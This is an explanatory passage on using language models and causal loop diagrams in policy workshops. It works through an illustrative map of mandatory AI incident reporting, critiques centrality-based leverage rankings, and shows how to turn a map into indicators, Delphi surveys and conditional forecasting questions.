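A draft by the facilitators gives people something to correct. Andersen and Richardson usually open with a "concept model", a tiny simulation with a few variables and loops, which takes about 20 minutes to present. The modeller points out its flaws and asks the group to help fix them. According to Luna-Reyes and colleagues, such a model should be technically correct but "agonizingly inadequate", and the worst result is that the group accepts it. For a qualitative map, five or six variables with an obvious gap would serve the same purpose.

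A language model can draft a full map before the meeting starts. In tests reported in *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (Leitch, 2026), two leading cloud models averaged 17 seconds per task. But a concept model is useful because it looks unfinished, and such a draft looks finished. Participants with little time may correct a few labels and leave the structure unchanged.

### What language models do well and badly

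The fullest set of scores comes from sd-ai, an open-source project that connects language models to modelling software. *BEAMS* (Metcalf and Schoenberg, 2026) reports pass rates for seven Google and Anthropic models.

| Task | Number of tests | Lowest and highest pass rates |
|---|---|---|
| Turning plain sentences into a causal map | 24 | 83–100% |
| Adding links to an existing map | 8 | 63–100% |
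| Following instructions, such as a minimum number of variables | 18 | 67–89% |
| Including the causes that experts consider essential | 3 | 0–33% |
| Explaining why a simulation model behaves as it does | 6 | 50–83% |
| Suggesting steps for building a model | 4 | 50–100% |
| Finding and explaining errors in a model | 7 | 71–100% |

The top four rows cover qualitative maps, and the models passed 72 to 89 per cent of those tests overall. The bottom three cover discussion, and the models passed 65 to 94 per cent of those tests. They passed only 52 to 63 per cent of the tests that required building simulations. Metcalf and Schoenberg conclude that the tools are better at discussion and basic qualitative tasks than at causal reasoning or fixing errors in simulations.

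The difference between the first and fourth rows matters most for a workshop. The sentence tests use invented nouns, so a model can't rely on what it already knows. A perfect score means the model can turn "more of this leads to less of that" into an arrow with a minus sign. Progress on this skill was quick, and OpenAI's o1 already scored 100 per cent in *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (2025).

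In the causal reasoning tests, the model reads a short text about a real situation and has to include every variable and link that experts consider essential. Drafting a map of AI risk in hospitals is much closer to this task. Four of the seven models passed one of the three tests, and the others passed none.

Three tests are too few for a firm conclusion, and Leitch warns that a single test moves the score by 33 percentage points. Leitch ran the same 53 map tests on a wider range of models, and a few, including OpenAI's o4-mini, passed two of these three. Developers have released more capable models since these evaluations, but they may help less than expected, because newer and more expensive models did not consistently score higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best overall result on map drawing, beating the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro.

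Language models also tend to draw too many links. Leitch found that, on tests that limited the size of the map, cloud models invented extra links 33 per cent of the time and models run on a local computer 49 per cent. *InsightFlow* (2026) compared maps that a language model and two people made from the same mental health patients' accounts. The model's maps contained an average of 1.06 triangles, against 0.40 and 0.14 for the two people. The model often added a direct link from A to C where a person might draw only a chain from A to B to C. The direct-link test would remove many of these extra links.

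The same weakness appears when a model has to judge individual links. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), a language model was right about the direction of a link 93.3 per cent of the time but right about whether a link existed only 66.4 per cent of the time. This limits how useful a model is for checking every pair of factors, which a group has no time to do. *The Agentic Leash* (2026) describes a version of this check in which the model looks in a source text for a verb that connects each pair and quotes the passage as its reason.

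Suppose a map of 30 variables has 60 real links among 870 possible links, and a model classifies both real and absent links correctly 66.4 per cent of the time. It would find about 40 of the real links and report about 272 false ones. About one suggestion in eight would be right, and the group would need more than five hours to sort the suggestions at a minute each. Requiring a quotation for each link should reduce the number of false ones, but it also limits the map to what somebody has already written.

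The choice of model and prompt also changes the result. *The Agentic Leash* reports that one prompt yielded 12 variables and another 15 from a newspaper article about ChatGPT by Henry Kissinger and co-authors. With the same prompts, GPT-4.1 produced 24 and 20. An organiser who uses a model's draft should record both the model and the prompt.

### Combining a model with a group

Izadbakhsh, Zarinbal and colleagues, in *A Hybrid Methodology to Bridge Expert Insight and AI Reasoning*, have the experts draw first. Their 2026 method has six steps, which they applied to falling birth rates and ageing populations:

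1. The team wrote a short account of what drives the problem.
2. Experts drew a causal loop diagram in three group sessions and a workshop.
3. ChatGPT-4o drew its own diagram from the same written account. Some variables and arrows were ambiguous and some loops did not close, so the team asked it to correct or explain them.
4. The team merged the two diagrams. The experts had concentrated on policy and social context, while the model had added general forces such as education and urbanisation.
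5. The model searched a collection of documents, including 28 journal articles, and proposed changes, giving a reason and a relevant passage for each. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation.
6. A panel of specialists reviewed the result and added age groups to show how long today's births take to affect the number of future parents.

Izadbakhsh and colleagues judge the merged map more coherent and better grounded than either source alone, but they didn't have outsiders compare it with the experts' map. The model's draft was also not fully independent, because it started from the team's account of the problem. Document retrieval works better for demography, which has a large literature, than for AI governance, where a link between a new reporting rule and companies' behaviour may be real even though nobody has published a paper on it. When a link like this has no citation,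 the team should ask the experts about it rather than remove it.

Experts who draw their own map before seeing the model's draft can't anchor on it, and working in this order takes little extra time in a half-day session. The organiser runs the model beforehand and keeps its list of variables hidden until the group has pooled its own. The facilitator then shows only the items the group lacks, in a different colour. An item stays if a participant can explain how it affects something on the map. This step should need only ten minutes, which can come out of the 40 set aside for challenges.

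If the whole exercise has to fit into an hour or two, having a model draft the map may be the only way to produce one. It is safer to have the model work from participants' own words, since it is best at turning sentences into arrows. *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a workflow that begins with stakeholders' description of the problem and has them check and refine the model's output at each of four steps. For a rapid map, each expert could email three sentences about what causes what, and the model could turn them into a draft that shows who contributed each arrow.

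How strongly a draft anchors a group is still uncertain. Metcalf and Schoenberg and Leitch scored the tools without a group. In *Exploring the Potential of Artificial Intelligence in System Mapping* (D'heur, 2024), 38 students in nine groups mapped a fishing simulation with a chatbot that led them through the task question by question. The survey afterwards covered how easy and helpful they found it, so it provides little evidence about whether they would have drawn something different without the chatbot. The case for hiding the draft therefore relies on what facilitators have learned about how people anchor one another.

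After the workshop, a model can check the map by listing unclear variables and arrows that contradict the notes. It should propose changes in a list rather than return a revised map, because Leitch found that locally run models, when asked to add to a map, often dropped existing links and invented new ones to close loops. Confidentiality also limits the use of cloud models, since the organiser must send participants' remarks to another company. The best model that Leitch ran on a desktop computer averaged 150 seconds per task and passed 77 per cent of the map tests, compared with 89 per cent for the best cloud model.

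### Signs that a map is failing

The same faults appear in maps made by people and by language models, and the facilitator can spot most of them while the group is still there to fix them.

| Failure | Sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A variable is an event | "The court ruling" can happen but can't rise or fall | Use what it changes, such as "compensation hospitals expect to pay per error" |
| A variable is a wish | Nobody can say what less of "proper oversight" would look like | Name the quantity behind it, such as "minutes spent checking each result" |
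| An arrow has no sign | Participants say that one thing "affects" another | Ask what happens when the first rises, and add a variable if there are two answers |
| The map is too dense | People need a guide to find the outcome | Apply the direct-link test, then split the map into parts |
| Nobody can narrate a loop | Participants read out the labels but can't say why each leads to the next | Add the missing step or remove the weakest link |

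A missing sign does more damage than it seems to, because one blank arrow leaves every loop that passes through it unclassified.

A few unnecessary links can make a map impossible to follow because loops multiply faster than links. No real map links every variable to every other, but this extreme case shows how fast loops multiply. Five variables with links in both directions between every pair have 20 links and 84 different loops. Ten variables connected in the same way have 90 links and more than 1.1 million loops.

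The Open University recommends checking a diagram by going round each loop and telling its story. The best person to do this is a participant who didn't propose the loop. For the repeat scans, the story might be, "Doctors with too many results to check miss more errors, the errors lead to repeat scans, and the scans give doctors even more to check." If the participant gets stuck, the link where they stopped needs work.

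## Reading a map of mandatory AI incident reporting, step by step

After the workshop, somebody has to work out what the finished map implies. This section does that for a map of a law that requires companies to report AI incidents to a regulator. The map and the numbers attached to it later are illustrative, and no group drew the map, but laws of this kind exist. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current deadlines. The EU AI Act gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. California gives developers of the most capable models 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York has adopted California's definition of an incident.

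### Nine variables and twelve links

Three variables need definitions. The strength of the reporting duty means how many kinds of incident companies must report, and in how much detail. Legal exposure is how much a company expects a filed report to cost it in fines and lawsuits. "Incidents" means all incidents in a year, reported or not.

| Link | Sign | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty → reports filed | + | Companies must report events they could once keep to themselves |
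| Reporting duty → legal exposure | + | Detailed reports give regulators and claimants more to use against a company |
| Legal exposure → reports filed | − | Companies read the rules narrowly or keep quiet |
| Reports filed → regulator's backlog | + | Officials have more to read |
| Regulator's backlog → speed of feedback | − | Companies wait longer for a reply |
| Speed of feedback → perceived value of reporting | + | A quick reply shows that somebody used the report |
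| Perceived value of reporting → reports filed | + | Staff take more trouble over doubtful cases |
| Reports filed → lessons shared | + | The regulator spots a pattern and warns other companies |
| Lessons shared → incidents | − | Companies fix known faults before they cause harm |
| Incidents → reports filed | + | There is more to report |
| Reports filed → public concern | + | Published reports reach the news |
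| Public concern → reporting duty | + | Legislators respond to voters |

### The four loops

Every loop on this map passes through "reports filed", so the quickest way to find all the loops is to start there and trace each path of arrows that leads back to it.

The arrow to the regulator's backlog starts the backlog loop. More reports lengthen the queue, companies wait longer for a reply, their staff begin to think reporting is pointless, and the companies file fewer reports. The signs are plus, minus, plus and plus, so the loop has one minus and is balancing.

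The arrow to "lessons shared" leads into the learning loop, which is also balancing. More reports produce more lessons (plus), more lessons lead to fewer incidents (minus), and fewer incidents leave companies with less to report (plus).

The arrow to public concern leads to the reporting duty, where the route splits into two loops. In the public pressure loop, reports alarm the public, legislators strengthen the duty, and companies file more reports. All three links are plus, which makes the loop reinforcing, and it is the only reinforcing loop on the map. The legal caution loop shares the first two links, but then the stronger duty raises companies' legal exposure, which makes them report less. That loop is balancing because it has three plus links and one minus.

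A balancing loop can be good or bad. The learning loop and the backlog loop both bring the number of reports back down, but reports fall in the learning loop because fewer people are being harmed, and in the backlog loop because companies have lost interest. The loops also work at different speeds. Company lawyers can react to a new duty within weeks, and a queue can build up in months. Lessons take longer to reach products, and legislators may need years to change the law, so the links from lessons to incidents and from concern to duty should both have a delay mark.

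### Whether a stronger duty brings in more reports

A stronger duty raises the number of reports directly and lowers it through legal exposure. As with the two bank accounts, the signs don't show which effect is larger, so the group has to suppose some sizes. Let a one-unit rise in the duty raise reports directly by 0.6 units and raise legal exposure by 0.5 units. The net effect is then:

0.6 + (0.5 × effect of exposure on reports)

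If one unit of exposure lowers reports by 0.8, the net effect is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. If it lowers reports by 1.4, the net effect is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, so the tougher law leads to fewer reports. The two routes cancel out if it lowers reports by 1.2.

These figures cover only the first round of effects. Suppose next that legislators fix the duty for several years, so that public concern can't change it, and leave the learning loop aside. Only the backlog loop remains. Let its gain be −0.5, meaning that each extra report eventually discourages half a report. If the first-round effect is +0.2 and the final change in reports is x, then:

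x = 0.2 − 0.5x, so x = 0.2 / 1.5, or about +0.13

If the backlog loop acts with a delay, the change in reports alternates above and below its final level, starting at 0.2, then 0.1, 0.15, 0.125, and so on towards 0.13. A regulator who took the first figure as the lasting result would overstate it by half. The loop makes the change smaller but does not reverse its direction, so a first-round effect of −0.1 would end at about −0.07.

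If public concern can change the duty, the public pressure loop and the legal caution loop both come back into play. They share the links from reports to concern and from concern to duty, so their combined gain is:

(reports to concern) × (concern to duty) × (net effect of duty on reports)

With 0.5 and 0.8 for the two shared links, the combined gain is 0.4 × 0.2 = +0.08 in the first case and 0.4 × −0.1 = −0.04 in the second. The link from legal exposure to reports therefore determines whether a stronger duty raises reporting at all, and whether public concern then amplifies or dampens changes in reporting. If the group has time to debate only one link, it should debate this one.

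### How well evidence supports the links

Because mandatory AI reporting is new, the evidence for these links comes from older industries. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews nine of them in the United States, including aviation, rail, nuclear power and healthcare. It cites a survey in which 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in court. The survey supports the minus sign but doesn't establish the size of the effect. The physicians were stating intentions, and a company that faces a penalty for not reporting may behave differently.

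Companies can also formally comply with reporting rules while disclosing little. When a US road safety regulator's disclosure rules were unclear, car manufacturers denied that defects existed or sent confusing answers, and one later recalled cars over the problem the regulator had raised. Wei and Heim add that firms that fear lawsuits may keep fewer records. A group that heard this might draw a minus link from legal exposure to lessons shared, because a regulator learns little from a vague report even if it arrives on time.

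The direct link from duty to reports has better support. According to one analysis that Wei and Heim cite, manufacturers, who are legally required to report, file 90 per cent of the reports in the US medicines regulator's central database. Dixon and Frase (2024) found in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. The 0.6 stands for how many extra reports a slightly stronger duty would bring in, and neither finding shows this.

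The conflict between the two routes comes from the purpose of the system. A regulator that wants to learn from mistakes needs companies to describe them frankly, but one that wants to hold companies to account will use those descriptions against them. Wei and Heim found few systems that do both. The one they treat as the gold standard, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, is meant only for learning. Aviation staff report voluntarily to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and with certain exceptions the aviation regulator can't use the reports for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

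The US railway regulator set up a similar confidential system, also run by NASA, but low legal exposure was not enough to attract most companies. Only 23 of about 800 joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. This is decent evidence for the link from perceived value to reports, but weaker evidence for the link before it, because we can't separate the speed of feedback from its quality in either case. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI, where developers compete hard, are reluctant to share technical data, and have almost no labour unions to help run such a scheme.

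They would resolve the conflict by running separate systems for separate purposes. Dixon and Frase similarly propose combining mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and an easy way for the public to report. On the map, "reports filed" would become at least two variables. The link from legal exposure would remain for mandatory reports of serious harm but would be much weaker for protected reports of near misses. If a group is split over whether a duty to report makes companies disclose less or more, its members may be thinking of different kinds of report.

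Near misses also affect the backlog. One estimate in Wei and Heim's review is that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as events that cause harm. A regulator that receives 40 reports of harm a year could receive up to 12,000 more if it asked for every near miss and companies complied. Wei and Heim therefore want thresholds low enough to catch new hazards but not so low that the regulator gets more reports than its staff can handle.

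A large backlog would also weaken the link from reports to lessons, because officials can't learn from reports they haven't read. The group could draw this as a minus link from backlog to lessons. This would create a new loop in which more reports increase the backlog, officials draw fewer lessons, more incidents happen and companies have more to report. Two of the loop's four links are minus, so it is reinforcing. Dixon and Frase recommend an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents, modeled on the boards that look for the root causes of transport accidents. Such an agency would be another variable missing from the map, since lessons depend on investigators as well as reports.

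The two links through public concern have the weakest support. Confidential reports never reach the news, and legislators may respond more to a single disaster than to the number of reports. A careful group would mark both links as assumptions.

### Fewer incidents or more silence

Suppose the regulator receives 60 reports in one year and 45 in the next. The number of reports is the number of incidents multiplied by the share that companies report:

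| Explanation | Incidents | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Second year, if products became safer | 75 | 60% | 45 |
| Second year, if companies became quieter | 100 | 45% | 45 |
| Second year, if both risks and silence grew | 125 | 36% | 45 |

The map shows how reports could fall while incidents either fall or rise. The learning loop reduces reports by reducing incidents. The backlog and legal caution loops reduce reports without preventing incidents, and incidents may then rise because fewer reports mean fewer lessons. Officials could therefore mistake a fall in reports for progress when incidents are starting to rise.

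Legal exposure might also prevent incidents by making companies more careful. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of US laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. These laws reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1 per cent on average, possibly because they deterred unsafe practices. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent.

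If deterrence works the same way for AI, the map needs a minus link from legal exposure to incidents. A fall in reports would then be even harder to interpret, because legal exposure could make companies more careful or less willing to report. Kesari avoided this problem by counting consumers' complaints, which don't depend on companies' willingness to report. An AI regulator could use complaints, insurance claims or hospital records, and perhaps public incident databases, although those also have gaps. Such checks work better where many people can see the same event. A study of aircraft hitting wildlife estimated that 91 per cent of collisions reached the US aviation regulator's records, which drew on at least ten systems besides the main one.

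Some harms are never reported because the rules don't cover them. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) assessed ten incidents using an eight-part test for deciding which ones need an international response, and compared the results with existing laws. They found that most legal triggers require proof of harm, even for events that are dangerous before anyone is hurt. In California, for example, the theft of an advanced model's weights (the numbers that make it work) meets the legal trigger only if it causes death or injury.

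Gomez and colleagues also found that regulators assess incidents one at a time and so miss harm that accumulates. At the peak of one episode, users of the chatbot Grok made about 6,700 sexualised images of people without their consent every hour, and each image might look minor by itself. Other harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. For harms like these, the plus link from incidents to reports may be close to zero. Because the study used ten chosen cases, it can show that such gaps exist but not what share of all incidents falls into them.

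Companies may also not know about an incident, and a stronger duty to report can't make them report what they never noticed. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

### Fixes that fail and other archetypes

Practitioners use the term "system archetypes" for combinations of loops that turn up in many systems. In one of these, "fixes that fail", a quick remedy relieves a problem but has a delayed side effect that brings the problem back. The Systems Thinker's *Fixes that Fail* gives the example of a company whose sales slump. A marketing promotion lifts sales but distracts managers from an ageing product range, so sales fall again, often further than before. The remedy forms a balancing loop, and the side effect a slower, reinforcing one.

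An incident regulator could fall into the same pattern. Suppose it clears its backlog by raising the severity threshold, so that companies stop reporting near misses. The backlog shrinks within weeks, but officials had relied on those reports to find faults before anyone was hurt. A year later, more people come to harm, reports of serious incidents pile up, and the regulator has a reason to raise the threshold again.

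The signs confirm the pattern. The quick loop has one minus sign: backlog raises the threshold, the threshold lowers reports, and reports raise the backlog. The slow loop has two: backlog raises the threshold, the threshold lowers the number of lessons, lessons lower incidents, incidents raise reports, and reports raise the backlog. Neither loop is on the nine-variable map because no arrow there runs from the backlog to the reporting rules. A group that knew the archetype might have asked what an overwhelmed regulator does next and found the missing arrow.

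The Systems Thinker's *Systems Archetypes III* (2016) groups this pattern with "shifting the burden", "escalation" and "drifting goals". In each, people try to stabilise a problem but make it worse over time, and they tend to carry on because of delays. Drifting goals would describe a regulator that can't meet its target of replying within 30 days and changes the target to 90. This closes the gap between target and performance without making replies any faster.

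Archetypes can mislead because they make good stories. A group that has just learned about "fixes that fail" can find one in almost any policy, but the structure alone doesn't prove that the fix will fail. With the higher threshold, the regulator might miss a few lessons but save thousands of hours.

### Why counting links is a poor way to find leverage points

On this map, "reports filed" has the most links, with seven. The reporting duty has three, and each of the other variables has two. Nobody can set the number of reports directly, although people reading a finished map tend to propose intervening at the variable with the most arrows. The number is the outcome of what companies, regulators and legislators do, and it has so many links partly because the example is about reporting.

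Network analysis has more refined alternatives to counting links, called centrality measures. Betweenness centrality scores a variable by how often it lies on the shortest route between two others. Closeness centrality scores it by how few steps separate it from the rest. McGlashan, Johnstone and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying a Systems Map*, used such measures to look for possible leverage points in a causal loop diagram of childhood obesity. On the nine-variable map, both measures rank "Reports filed" first, as counting links does. It lies on the shortest route for 49 of the 56 ordered pairs of other variables, and it reaches the others in 1.9 steps on average, compared with 2.25 for the reporting duty.

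In *Using network analysis to identify leverage points based on causal loop diagrams*, Crielaard, Quax and colleagues (2023) found 29 papers that used centrality this way to rank variables, 22 of them published since 2021. To test whether the rankings were reliable, they drew a baseline map about obesity and social norms and four variants of it. The first variant added intermediate steps, the second added those steps plus the quantities needed to calculate them, the third merged two loops into one, and the fourth removed a redundant variable. Each choice was defensible, and all five maps described the same system.

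They scored every version of the map on betweenness and closeness, both with and without arrow direction. The rankings shifted on three of the four measures and stayed mostly stable only on closeness with arrow direction. For example, after they added intermediate steps, an individual's body mass index overtook the group's norm on betweenness. A policymaker who followed that ranking would have switched from community-wide campaigns to helping individuals change their diets, even though only the map's level of detail had changed.

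Link counts are open to the same problem, although Crielaard and colleagues did not test them. If an official in the workshop insisted on adding "number of staff", "time per report" and "duplicate reports" as causes of the backlog, the backlog would go from two links to five and have more links than the reporting duty, even though nothing about the regulator had changed.

Crielaard and colleagues also argue that the measures ignore much of what a causal loop diagram records, and most of their objections apply to the nine-variable map:

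- Centrality takes no account of signs. The reporting duty has an arrow to reports and an arrow to legal exposure, and both count in its favour even though their effects on reporting conflict.
- The two measures follow shortest routes. The shortest route from duty to reports is the direct one, so the detour through legal exposure drops out, and with it the possibility that the law backfires.
- They treat all variables as the same kind of thing. A change in public concern across a whole country counts the same as a change in one office's backlog.
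- They assume that variables don't overlap, but a regulator's feedback to a company may itself be one of the lessons shared.
- They score one variable at a time. Legal protection for reports and extra staff to answer them might achieve more together than either would alone, and no ranking would reveal it.

This paper shows that the rankings are unstable and rest on doubtful assumptions. It doesn't simulate interventions, so it can't show how often a top-ranked variable would be the wrong one to intervene on. Dablander and Hinne (2019) tested that in *Node centrality measures are a poor substitute for causal inference*. They generated random causal networks of 10 to 50 variables, produced data from each, used the data to estimate a network without arrows, and checked whether the most central variable also had the greatest causal effect. In most cases, choosing the most central variable by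 link count, betweenness or closeness was no better than choosing at random.

Those networks contained no feedback loops, and the measures used only the version without arrows, so the test was harsher than reading a causal loop diagram would be. Van Elteren, Quax and Sloot came closer to a system with feedback in *The dynamic importance of nodes is poorly predicted by static topological features* (2019). They simulated interventions on networks of 10 to 12 nodes, in which each node switches between two states under the influence of its neighbours. The best-connected nodes were generally not the ones that drove the system. Quax and Sloot also co-wrote the 2023 critique, so the two papers are not independent. But the three studies use different methods, and none supports picking the variable with the most links.

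Researchers still rank variables by centrality, for instance in *Systems Modeling of the Water-Energy-Food-Ecosystems Nexus*, a study of a dry region in southern Spain. The closest thing to a reply is a 2026 conference abstract, *Screening potential leverage points in complex systems using an analytical framework*, which proposes eigenvector centrality as part of a first screening of large maps. This measure gives a variable a high score if its neighbours also have high scores. The screening only suggests hypotheses for a later simulation, which is a reasonable defence. Eigenvector centrality was also the exception in Dablander and Hinne's tests, where it identified influential variables fairly well.

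Even so, the top-ranked variable depends on which way the measure follows the arrows. "Reports filed" ranks first on the nine-variable map when the measure uses incoming arrows, as the abstract proposes, but the reporting duty ranks first, by 1.12 to 1, when it uses outgoing arrows. Neither version accounts for the possibility that the duty might reduce reporting.

Some of the critics now prefer a rough simulation. In *Diagrams-to-Dynamics (D2D)*, also a 2026 conference abstract, a user labels each variable by its role, such as whether it accumulates or stays constant. Software then uses the arrows and signs to simulate possible interventions and reports how uncertain the results are. D2D's rankings agreed better with a model built from data than centrality rankings did, but the comparison used only one map.

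Without software, a group can start with the things somebody has the power to change and trace each one forward to the outcome the group cares about, which on this map is incidents. Legislators can change the duty, and the regulator's budget affects how quickly it gives feedback. Legislators can also change a link. Crielaard and colleagues point out that Donella Meadows's best-known list of leverage points includes the rules and goals of a system and the strength of its loops, none of which is a single variable on a map. A law that protected reports from use in court would weaken the link from duty to legal exposure. If it halved that link from 0.5 to 0.25, a stronger duty would raise reports by 0.6 − (0.25 × 1.4) = 0.25 even in the pessimistic case, instead of lowering them by 0.1. The law might also remove some of the deterrence that Kesari found, so the group would need to trace that route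 to incidents too before recommending the law.

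## Turning a map into policy, research and forecasting questions

The official who commissioned a map can rarely act on the map alone. A scoping document of a few pages is more useful. It turns disputed links into research questions, variables into indicators with data sources, loops into side effects to monitor, and factors the group left out into stated limits.

### A scoping document for incident reporting

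Three elements of the incident reporting map, and one factor missing from it, could produce these entries:

| Part of the map | Becomes | Entry in the scoping document |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed link from legal exposure to reports filed | Research question | How many fewer serious incidents do companies report when courts can use the reports as evidence? |
| Speed of feedback | Indicator | Median days from filing to the regulator's first written reply, each quarter, from the regulator's case records |
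| Legal caution loop | Side effect to monitor | After each tightening of the duty, do reports fall while customers' complaints stay level or rise? |
| Independent investigators (missing) | Stated limit | The map can't help decide whether to set up an investigation agency |

To answer the research question and settle the dispute, researchers could compare reporting before and after a legislature protects reports from use in court, much as Kesari did with changes to data breach laws in US states.

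An indicator is more useful if officials agree in advance what they will do when it changes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends such triggers for AI policy. For example, the ministry could promise to review the regulator's staffing if the median reply time exceeds 30 days for two quarters in a row.

A map's stated limits cover only the omissions its makers know about. In *Tackling Obesities*, the technical report on the British government's 2007 obesity map, Vandenbroeck, Goossens and Clemens say they left out existing and planned policies, the effects of obesity on health, and countries other than the UK. According to *A Community Based Systems Diagram of Obesity Causes*, a later group of local people named two factors that the map doesn't address directly, water quality and subsidies for sports programmes.

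### Writing a forecasting question

To turn the indicator into a forecasting question, the organiser adds a date, a threshold and a rule for deciding the answer:

*For serious AI incidents that companies report in 2028, will the median time to the regulator's first written reply exceed 30 days?*

- The answer is yes if the regulator's annual report gives a median above 30 calendar days, and no if it gives 30 or fewer.
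- Automatic acknowledgements don't count as replies.
- Reports still unanswered on 31 March 2029 count as having waited more than 30 days.
- If the regulator publishes no figure on this basis by 30 June 2029, the organiser requests the data. If none arrives by 31 December 2029, the question is void.

Without the third rule, a regulator could look fast by answering the easy cases and ignoring the rest. The threshold stays at 30 days even if the regulator relaxes its own target. The last rule could void the question in some of the worst cases, because an overwhelmed regulator may be the least likely to publish its figures.

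### Putting questions to a larger panel

Eight people in a workshop can't show what the wider field believes, but a Delphi survey can put the map's open questions to many more experts and record how far they disagree. Two recent Delphi studies on AI show what this adds, although neither began from a systems map.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks from an existing taxonomy. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming no additional AI-specific safeguards and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective ones. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more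 than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years.

Without new safeguards, the panel's average estimate of the probability of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. With safeguards, it stayed above 10 per cent for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. The average for competition between AI developers or states fell from about 17 to 7 per cent.

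These figures give a sense of scale that a map lacks, but they are averages of beliefs. Saeri and colleagues note that experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. The survey also left "pragmatic" safeguards undefined, so the drop from 17 to 7 per cent can't show which policy would work. The taxonomy separated risks that affect each other, such as disinformation and loss of trust in institutions. Some participants described feedback loops in their comments that a map could have recorded, such as companies developing AI being well placed to capture its benefits and so becoming even more powerful.

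Saeri and colleagues also distinguish disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. Better evidence could show who is exposed to a risk, but not who ought to be responsible for it. The organiser of a mapping workshop should sort disputed links the same way before calling them research questions.

A policy Delphi explores disagreement about policy options instead of seeking consensus. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, used one to study AI governance in the EU. They drew their questions from background research and tested them at an expert roundtable in Brussels. In 2024 they invited 203 specialists, of whom 29 answered at least one round, with 22 in the first and 19 in the second.

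In the first round, participants judged how likely and how desirable various developments were. Eighty-six per cent considered strong global AI governance by the end of the decade desirable, but only 28 per cent thought it likely. In the second round, 84 per cent said enforcement resources were important for keeping EU regulation up to date, while 61 per cent said the same of a technology-neutral definition of AI. Eighty per cent opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation.

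That last figure might have been lower with more companies on the panel, since two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry. With about 20 respondents, one changed answer moves a result by about five percentage points. Ojanen and colleagues set their thresholds for low, medium and high consensus at 60, 70 and 80 per cent, so two such changes could alter a result's label. The study can't show whether discussion changed anyone's mind, because newcomers joined the second round and the questions changed.

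Asking separately about desirability and likelihood would still help with the incident map. If a panel thought legal protection for reports desirable but unlikely, the ministry would need a plan that worked without it.

### Conditional forecasts

Officials who know only that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening know little about whether their decisions would change that chance. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend conditional forecasts, which give the chance of B if A happens. For the disputed link, the organiser could ask forecasters how likely companies are to file at least 20 per cent more reports in 2028 than in 2027 if, by the end of 2027, legislators have protected reports from use in court. The organiser could then ask how likely the same increase is if legislators haven't done so.

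Suppose the answers are 60 and 35 per cent. If the forecasters also give protection a 30 per cent chance of becoming law, the overall chance of that rise in reports is:

(0.30 × 0.60) + (0.70 × 0.35) = 0.425, or 42.5 per cent

The 25-point gap suggests the link matters, but it isn't necessarily the effect of the law. Legislators may be more likely to protect reports where companies already trust the regulator, and those companies might report more anyway. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the guide to a commercial forecasting tool, treats the effect of a choice as a separate, causal question. To get closer to answering that question, the organiser can ask forecasters to imagine that a coin toss decided whether the law passed.

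Conditional forecasts help when a prediction could change what it predicts. For example, a forecast of slow replies might prompt the ministry to hire staff, which would make the forecast wrong. Making separate forecasts with and without extra staff avoids this problem. But only one of the two conditions will occur, so nobody can check the other forecast against events, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out.

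A large map can suggest more questions than forecasters have time to answer. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to choose among them. They interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records, about events that would change their estimate of the chance that AI nearly wipes out humanity by 2100. From the interviews they wrote 75 questions with precise rules for resolving them. One question about AI systems taking away people's rights resolves as yes if, for example, AI systems in a country stop at least 5 per cent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election by 2030.

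Eight superforecasters then rated the questions. The researchers calculated each question's value of information, meaning how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their estimate of the final outcome. In a simple version of the calculation, each possible change is multiplied by its probability. Suppose an official sees a 40 per cent chance that AI incidents will rise by 2030:

| Question | Chance of yes | Estimate after yes | Estimate after no | Expected change |
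|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will replies take more than 30 days? | 50% | 50% | 30% | 10 points |
| Will a company destroy its incident records? | 2% | 90% | 39% | 2 points |

The scandal would change the official's estimate far more if it happened, but the question about replies is worth five times as much because its answer is so uncertain.

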